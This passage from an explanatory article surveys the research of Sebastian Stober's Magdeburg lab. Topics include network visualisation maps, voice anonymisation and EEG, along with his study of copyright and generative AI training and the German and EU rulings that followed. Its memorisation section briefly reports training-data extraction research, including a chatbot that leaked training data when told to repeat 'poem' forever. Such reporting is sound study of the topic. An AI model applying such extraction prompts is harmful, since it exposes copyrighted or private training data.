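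A more realistic example used VGG16, an image-recognition network that developers often build on for other tasks. Krug and colleagues ran it on FairFace, a set of photographs of faces balanced by age, gender and race. They drew one map for each of the dataset's seven "race" categories and, for comparison, one for each of seven random groups of faces. The category maps were clearly easier to tell apart than the random ones, except for the "Latino-Hispanic" map, which looked like a random group's. The maps for "Black" and "Indian" were especially similar.

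Krug and colleagues called this a racial bias in the network's representations, but stressed that a program built on VGG16 need not make biased decisions. This caution matters because a network that responds to colour and shape will almost inevitably register visible differences between faces. The maps show that information about race is available to any later program, but not whether that program uses it. The researchers recommended using the maps to decide which biases to test for.

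The last example came closest to CogXAI's aim of catching malfunctions during training. The researchers saved a network after each of the 1,875 steps of a short training run and drew maps for different stages. Shapes appeared after about 20 steps and changed very little after about 500. Some digits settled earlier than others, which suggests they were easier to learn. But the researchers took the positions of the neurons from the finished network, so they could only draw the maps after training, too late to correct the network while it was learning.

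Krug and colleagues described the maps as interpretable without expert knowledge of machine learning, but they reported no test with non-experts, so this claim remains unproven. They also acknowledged that getting useful insight from the maps takes practice, and advised people to begin with toy examples. A person still has to find out what the neurons in a red region respond to, and even that falls far short of fully understanding how the network works.

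Valerie Krug completed a doctoral thesis on the subject under Stober in 2024 and still works at the institute. In 2025 Krug, Florian Röhrbein and Stober returned to faces with a paper on measuring "intersectional" bias, or bias involving a combination of attributes, such as age and gender.

### Back to sums

Maps are a way to study a network after training. The lab also builds models that are easier to interpret from the start, and here it has come back to something like the weighted sum in Stober's thesis. An additive model, in its basic form, computes

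g(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n),

where b is a constant and each function f_i depends on only one input. A person can plot each function and see exactly what its input contributes. In the thesis, each function was simply a facet's distance multiplied by its weight. Newer additive models can learn curves of any shape.

Stober, Vegenshanti Dsilva and Johannes Schleiss used a model from this family, the explainable boosting machine, to predict which students are at academic risk (2023). In 2025 Jana Hüls, Jan-Ole Perschewski and Stober presented INAM, an additive model for images. Images are hard for additive models because a pixel means little without the pixels around it, and a plain sum cannot capture effects that depend on several inputs at once. Stober had accepted a similar limitation in his work on music.

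### Brains as prediction machines

While CogXAI brought methods from brain research to artificial networks, André Ofner worked on models meant to describe both. His doctoral thesis under Stober, *Modelling canonical computations in brains and machines with the Free Energy Principle* (2023), takes up a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, the brain constantly guesses the causes of what it senses and tries to keep a quantity called free energy low:

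F = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)) − ln p(x)

In this formula, x is the sensory input, z is its hidden causes and q(z) is the brain's current guess about them. The first term measures how far the guess is from the best possible one, and is never negative. The second term is the "surprise", which is large when the input is improbable. Free energy is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the two get closer as the brain improves its guess.

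Predictive coding is the proposal that each level of a brain or network predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. In 2020 Ofner and Stober used a network of this kind to divide sound into segments and so locate candidate evoked potentials in EEG. This could make it easier to average the EEG responses, since it is often unclear when the relevant events happen in continuous music.

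Stober also continued to work on EEG with Amirali Vahid, Christian Beste and others. In 2019 they found that deep learning on EEG recordings could distinguish children with ADHD from healthy children.

### Hiding a voice and keeping its emotion

Much of the lab's work on speech concerns voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another speaker saying the same words. It can protect a person's identity, but it can also remove the emotion from their voice. In 2023 Arnab Das, Suhita Ghosh, Tim Polzehl and Stober presented StarGAN-VC++, a system designed to preserve more of the emotion. Emo-StarGAN followed the same year, with Yamini Sinha and Ingo Siegert as further co-authors. It can take recordings of any speaker, and its training does not require different people to read the same sentences.

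From December 2021 to July 2025, according to the institute's annual report, Stober and Siegert worked with the Technical University of Berlin and the Charité hospital on AnonymPrevent, a project on anonymous remote counselling for people who are sexually attracted to children. The Charité offers them preventive therapy, but shame and fear of exclusion keep people away. Anonymizing their voices might make it easier for them to call, but therapists need to hear a caller's emotions and personality to make a clinical assessment. The project investigated whether anonymity would make people more willing to accept treatment and whether it would interfere with the therapy.

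A second project with Siegert, Medinym, ran until December 2025 and dealt with patient records and recorded conversations between doctors and patients. The researchers wanted to remove identifying information while keeping the data useful for research or diagnosis. This is especially hard with speech disorders, because an unusual way of speaking can be both a symptom and a clue to who is speaking. In 2023 Stober and others worked on anonymising stuttered speech. The OVGU Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Publications* lists a successor from 2026, Phy-VC, a voice conversion method for pathological speech that Ghosh, Sinha, Stober and colleagues presented at the Interspeech conference in Sydney.

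### AI for engineers

Stober also helped set up a bachelor's degree in AI Engineering, which combines AI with engineering and a field of application chosen by the student. Magdeburg developed it with four other universities in Saxony-Anhalt (Anhalt, Harz, Magdeburg-Stendal and Merseburg). The project had federal funding from December 2021 to November 2025. The partners surveyed companies about what they needed from graduates and planned to admit the first students in the winter semester of 2023.

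Schleiss worked on the project and wrote his doctoral thesis on the same subject, *Integrating artificial intelligence competencies in engineering education* (2025), under Stober's supervision. He and Stober had already published a framework in 2023, with Matthias Carl Laupichler and Tobias Raupach, for planning AI courses in particular disciplines. It addresses the problem that a mechanical engineer and a doctor need different things from an AI course.

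### Images, traffic lights and EEG again

Several of the lab's recent papers deal with image recognition, including three from autumn 2025 listed in the bibliographic database csauthors. One, *Saccadic Vision for Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, is named after the eye's quick jumps from one detail to the next. Fine-grained classification means telling very similar things apart, such as related species of birds. Another is about canonicalization, which brings an object into a standard position before a network classifies it. This helps because a network trained on upright pictures can fail on the same object when it is tilted.

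Other work is closer to everyday use. Dominik Eckert, another of Stober's doctoral students, completed a thesis in 2025 on making diagnostic details easier to see in X-ray images. In the PASCAL project, which ran until April 2025, Johann Schmidt and Stober worked with the Magdeburg company Thorsis Technologies on traffic lights that adjust to predicted traffic. They planned to train the controllers on simulations and live data from a test area in the city. The AI Co-Working Lab, which runs until 2027, is a project on cooperation between people and machines in factories. Its eight researchers include Stober and Andreas Nürnberger, who supervised Stober's doctorate.

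The group still works on EEG. At a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ayşe Betül Yüce, Stober and colleagues presented a comparison of components for EEG foundation models. Such models are large networks trained on many recordings and then adapted to a particular task. This approach could help with the shortage of data that had held back Stober's experiments with OpenMIIR. One of the components was a model trained on other kinds of time series.

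## What part has he played in the dispute over copyright and AI training?

In September 2024 Stober and Tim W. Dornis, a law professor at Leibniz University Hannover, published a study of whether companies may train generative models, which produce new text, images, speech or music, on copyrighted works without the authors' permission. Dornis and Stober (2024) concluded in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* that no exception in German or EU copyright law covers such training in any way that matters in practice.

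Initiative Urheberrecht (Authors' Rights Initiative), an alliance of 45 German organisations, commissioned and funded the study. The alliance represents about 140,000 authors and performers, who stand to gain from the study's conclusion because AI companies would have to buy licences. Dornis and Stober stated that the views were entirely their own. They told heise online in an interview, *Copyright and AI training*, that they had begun with "an absolutely open mind".

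Stober wrote the chapter on the technology and Dornis wrote the chapters on the law. Much of Stober's evidence comes from other researchers' published experiments, which anyone can check, so the funding matters less there. The funding is a better reason for caution about the dispute's central question, whether generative training counts as a form of data analysis.

The two professors presented the study in the European Parliament, where Dornis said of the training, "This is a copyright infringement." According to heise online's *Study for rights holders*, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the Parliament, welcomed the findings. Hanna Möllers, legal adviser to the German Journalists' Association, called the practice large-scale theft of intellectual property.

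### The exception in dispute

The dispute is about the text and data mining (TDM) exception in a 2019 EU directive. The directive defines TDM as any automated analysis of digital text and data that aims to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot forbid it. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone, including companies, but they must delete the copies once they no longer need them for mining. Owners can opt out of Article 4, for instance through robots.txt, a file on a website with instructions for programs that collect its pages.

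When Dornis and Stober wrote, the prevailing view in Europe was that Article 4 covered training generative AI. Its supporters also cited the EU's AI Act of 2024. Dornis replied that neither the Act's wording nor its drafting history settles the matter, because the lawmakers had not examined how the technology works.

### Where the copies arise

Stober's chapter follows the data from the web to the finished model. A crawler, a program that moves from link to link, holds each page in working memory only until it has extracted the relevant data, which it stores permanently. The people who build the collection filter out duplicates and unwanted material. They often strip the metadata from images to protect privacy, which can also remove the photographer's name. Checking the licence of every item is extremely difficult at this scale.

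Some collections link to works instead of containing them. LAION-5B, a well-known dataset for training image generators, is a list of web addresses with descriptions of the pictures found there. The copying happens later, whenever someone downloads the pictures, and the dataset's open licence covers only the list.

Before training, developers convert the works into a form that a network can process. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn sound into a picture of its frequencies over time. Stober regards the result as another encoding of the same work, since the original can usually be recovered almost without loss. These copies usually exist only during training. Few people dispute that collecting and preparing the data involves copying in the legal sense, but there is disagreement about whether an exception permits it.

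It is harder to determine whether the finished model also contains copies, and Stober began with two points against this. First, the networks in current generative models have no separate store for data, only the adjustable numbers that determine their output. Second, using those numbers to retain particular examples works against the aim of training, which is to learn patterns that also apply to new cases. A model trained on a large dataset can hold at most small fractions of it. Retaining an example is useful only if it comes up often, like a stock phrase, a logo or Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

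### The evidence for memorization

Even so, Stober found ample evidence that current models memorize some of their training data, meaning that they retain examples in a way that allows them to be reproduced wholly or almost wholly. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025), a later article for music researchers, distinguishes memorization from "regurgitation", the appearance of memorized material in the output. A model that regurgitates a passage that was not in the prompt must have memorized it, but a memorized passage may not appear in the output until someone finds the right prompt.

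A little arithmetic shows why regurgitation is such strong evidence. A language model produces text one token at a time, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, x_n) = Π p(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1))

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 each time, which would be high for ordinary prose. The chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is then 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. If the model has memorized the passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance is about 61%.

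Stober relied on an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, who prompted language models with excerpts from their training data and checked whether the models continued them correctly. Within a family of models, the larger ones memorized two to five times as much as the smaller ones. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract, and longer prompts made extraction easier by orders of magnitude. Stober suggested that a long, specific prompt gives the model a kind of "tunnel vision", in which only the next token of the memorized text is at all likely, and that each further token strengthens this effect.

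When Nasr and colleagues asked a chatbot to repeat the word "poem" forever, it eventually stopped and began to output fragments of its training data. Stober offered the same explanation for this odder result. He thought the endless repetition might push the model so far from anything it had learned to handle that a faint association with a memorized text was enough to make it reproduce that text. He acknowledged that nobody had established this and that testing it would require direct access to the models.

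With images, the copies are rarely exact. Somepalli and colleagues found that the image generator Stable Diffusion could reproduce details and structures from its training pictures. When a prompt contained the phrase "canvas wall art print", a particular sofa from the training data appeared about 20% of the time. But the researchers used prompts from the training data, which probably increased the copying. In their experiments, models trained on more data also copied less.

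These results justify Stober's conclusion that current language models and image generators memorize parts of their training data. They don't show how much a given model has memorized, or whether it has memorized a particular song or novel. The later article also cites work by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that different measures of memorization often disagree and that even optimal learning of a language involves some memorization. In 2024 Stober had called memorizing unimportant material a sign of a badly trained model. If Ghosh and colleagues are right, better training will not remove the problem entirely.

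### From memorized text to an illegal copy

Dornis concluded that, in legal terms, training creates reproductions "inside" the model, even though nobody can open the model and read them. Stober and Dornis compare the model to a music CD or an ancient papyrus, which holds information whether or not anyone can decode it. On this view, anyone who shares such a model, or offers it online to users in Germany, would also be making the works available to the public there. Dornis argued that this would let authors sue in German courts even if a company had trained its model abroad.

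This argument is strong for works that a model has been shown to have memorized. But Dornis and Stober claim more broadly in their summary that training extracts the works' protected expression and represents it in the model, which amounts to copying the works. Stober's chapter doesn't establish this for every work in the training data. If a model can store only small fractions of its data, most works may have left nothing recoverable in it.

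### Is generative training a kind of mining?

Stober's second contribution was to compare generative training with data mining as computer scientists understand it. He used the textbook definition of data mining, which is extracting useful, interesting and new knowledge from large collections of data. A data mining program only needs to capture the features of the data that help with its task.

He did not claim that the techniques always differ. Researchers can train a generative model as one step in a mining process, for instance to identify patterns of behaviour in videos of laboratory animals. In that case, generating data is only a way to train the network to form a useful description of the videos. By this standard, the auto-encoders that Stober had trained on EEG recordings were also tools for mining. A company that trains a model to produce pictures mainly wants good pictures, and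 learning about artistic style is secondary. The trained network is also a black box, so even its developers gain little knowledge from it.

Stober said in the heise interview that generative training yields no new insights and that the models "can only generate further data that is similar to the training data". He called this "a completely different purpose". He accepted that the law allows people to collect data for training AI models in general, and objected only to extending that permission to generative ones.

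Dornis also distinguished between a work's meaning and its form. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas. Dornis argued that lawmakers designed the TDM exception for extracting information, whereas a generative model also has to learn the expression to imitate it. He also argued that lawmakers had not foreseen such models in 2019, and that an exception for them would fail the "three-step test" of international copyright law. Under that test, exceptions must be limited to special cases and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's interests.

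Stober's comparison helps show what developers are trying to achieve, but it is a weak basis for deciding what the law permits. The directive's definition is broader than the textbooks' because it does not require that the information be new or interesting, or that a person understand it. The two purposes also overlap more than he suggested. His own examples of what text mining can produce include a summary of the world's news, which people now ask chatbots for, and a language model trained to generate text can also classify or analyse it.

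The opt-out was also disputed. When heise online asked in the interview whether authors could simply use it, Dornis answered that nobody can add a notice to books already in print, that works already online are hard to label completely, and that authors cannot be sure crawlers will comply.

### What he asked of music researchers

Stober presented the argument to his old field, music information retrieval, in a virtual talk at the 2024 ISMIR conference. As an experiment, he and Dornis used ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 to turn the transcript into a first draft of *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, which they then rewrote and extended. According to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Generative AI, TDM and the phenomenon of training data memorization* (2025), they submitted it to ISMIR's journal. They later revised it to cover new court rulings.

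In the article, Stober and Dornis reassure researchers that most traditional MIR counts as TDM, including recognising chords, separating instruments and finding a song from a hummed tune. But a dataset collected lawfully for such work may not be lawful to use for training a music generator, and its creators could face legal risks if others use it that way. Stober and Dornis therefore advise researchers to ask for permission before any generative training.

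Stober and Dornis also extend the argument to the United States, where companies rely on "fair use". American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. They consider the market effect the most important, because a model can produce works that compete with those it learned from. Stober and Dornis call reliance on fair use "rather shaky".

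The first American rulings were less favourable to authors than this suggests. In 2025, federal judges in California granted the AI companies summary judgment over training on books in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The article reports these judgments but later says, inconsistently, that the courts had declined to decide fair use at an early stage. It is more reliable on the reasoning of Judge Chhabria in the Meta case, who accepted that a flood of machine-made books could harm the market for human ones. Meta won because the authors had offered no evidence of such harm.

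The most practical part of the article is about documentation. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, a phrase that Stober and Dornis find too vague. They propose three levels of detail:

1. For data from the web, researchers record at least the source addresses, the dates and any metadata that came with the files.
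2. For licensed or digitised music, they add the standard codes that identify recordings and compositions.
3. Where there are no codes, they use audio fingerprinting, an established MIR technique, to match each recording against public databases.

The MTG-Jamendo dataset has more than 55,000 tracks with known licences and detailed metadata. AudioSet, by contrast, identifies its clips by their YouTube addresses, and when someone downloaded it again in 2023, only about 84% of the original balanced training set was still available.

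Stober and Dornis also want papers to state where their data came from and whether the artists consented. They ask whether the MIR community should accept sponsorship from companies that infringe copyright on a massive scale, and whether it should ban papers that use poorly documented datasets, but leave both questions open.

In 2024 Stober also suggested a technical remedy, in line with his work on explaining neural networks. A generative model could keep its data in a separate memory, so that people could trace which stored items contributed to an output. Researchers had tried such memories in other kinds of networks by 2016, but he knew of no generative model that used one.

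### Hamburg and Munich

The first relevant German ruling came in the same month as the study. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, for using his photographs to create datasets. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim, according to the law firm REVERA, because creating a dataset for non-commercial research counted as text and data mining. The court did not decide whether the commercial exception also applied.

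The case was about collecting data, not training a generative model, so the ruling neither confirms nor refutes the study's main claim. It does allow research groups to collect data that companies may later use for training, and this separation between collecting and training worries Stober and Dornis. The case then went to the Hamburg Higher Regional Court, which ruled in 2025. Stober and Dornis cite both decisions in discussing when an opt-out counts as machine-readable.

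In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a lawsuit over song lyrics that GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, had brought against OpenAI. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and that this was an unlawful reproduction. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a further claim about the false attribution of altered lyrics.

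The ruling supports the parts of the study on copies inside models and in their output, but not the claim that the text and data mining (TDM) exception never applies to generative training. Slides by the law professor Förster (2026) show that the court accepted the preparation of training data as TDM and excluded only the memorization. The European Audiovisual Observatory also noted that the ruling covered only nine songs.

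Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. According to Förster, Franz Hofmann is largely convinced by the court's view of reproduction in the model. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* calls some of the court's reasoning helpful and some unconvincing. Dornis and Stober wrote a critical article on the ruling for the German law journal *GRUR*, warning of "TDM whitewashing". OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026.

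### The EU Court of Justice

According to Verfassungsblog (2025), it was still unsettled in the summer of 2025 whether the exception covers generative training and whether a model is itself a copy. By then, the EU Court of Justice had received its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, had sued Google over the use of its articles by the Gemini chatbot.

On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court's judges, agreed in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that using protected works for training involves reproducing them. But he concluded that the TDM exception generally permits this, and that the three-step test does not require a different reading. This is the most serious setback so far for the study's central legal claim, because he rejected both Dornis's interpretation of the exception and his fallback argument.

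According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar would not, however, let developers take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical barriers. He is stricter here than Stober and Dornis, who had read the exception for non-commercial research as covering even pirated files that anyone can download. He also trusts the opt-out more than Dornis does. He considers robots.txt a suitable way to object, and says authors can use the AI Act's training-data summaries to check whether developers comply. Stober and Dornis fear those summaries will be too vague.

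Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, but not if it merely reports the facts. This partly fits the study's view that output can infringe copyright, but Szpunar was writing about articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web as it answers, not text memorized in training.

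Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, although the judges often follow such opinions. They have begun deliberating and have set no date for a judgment. They might not rule on training, because Szpunar advised them to reject the questions about it as hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He gave his view on training only for completeness, and warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.
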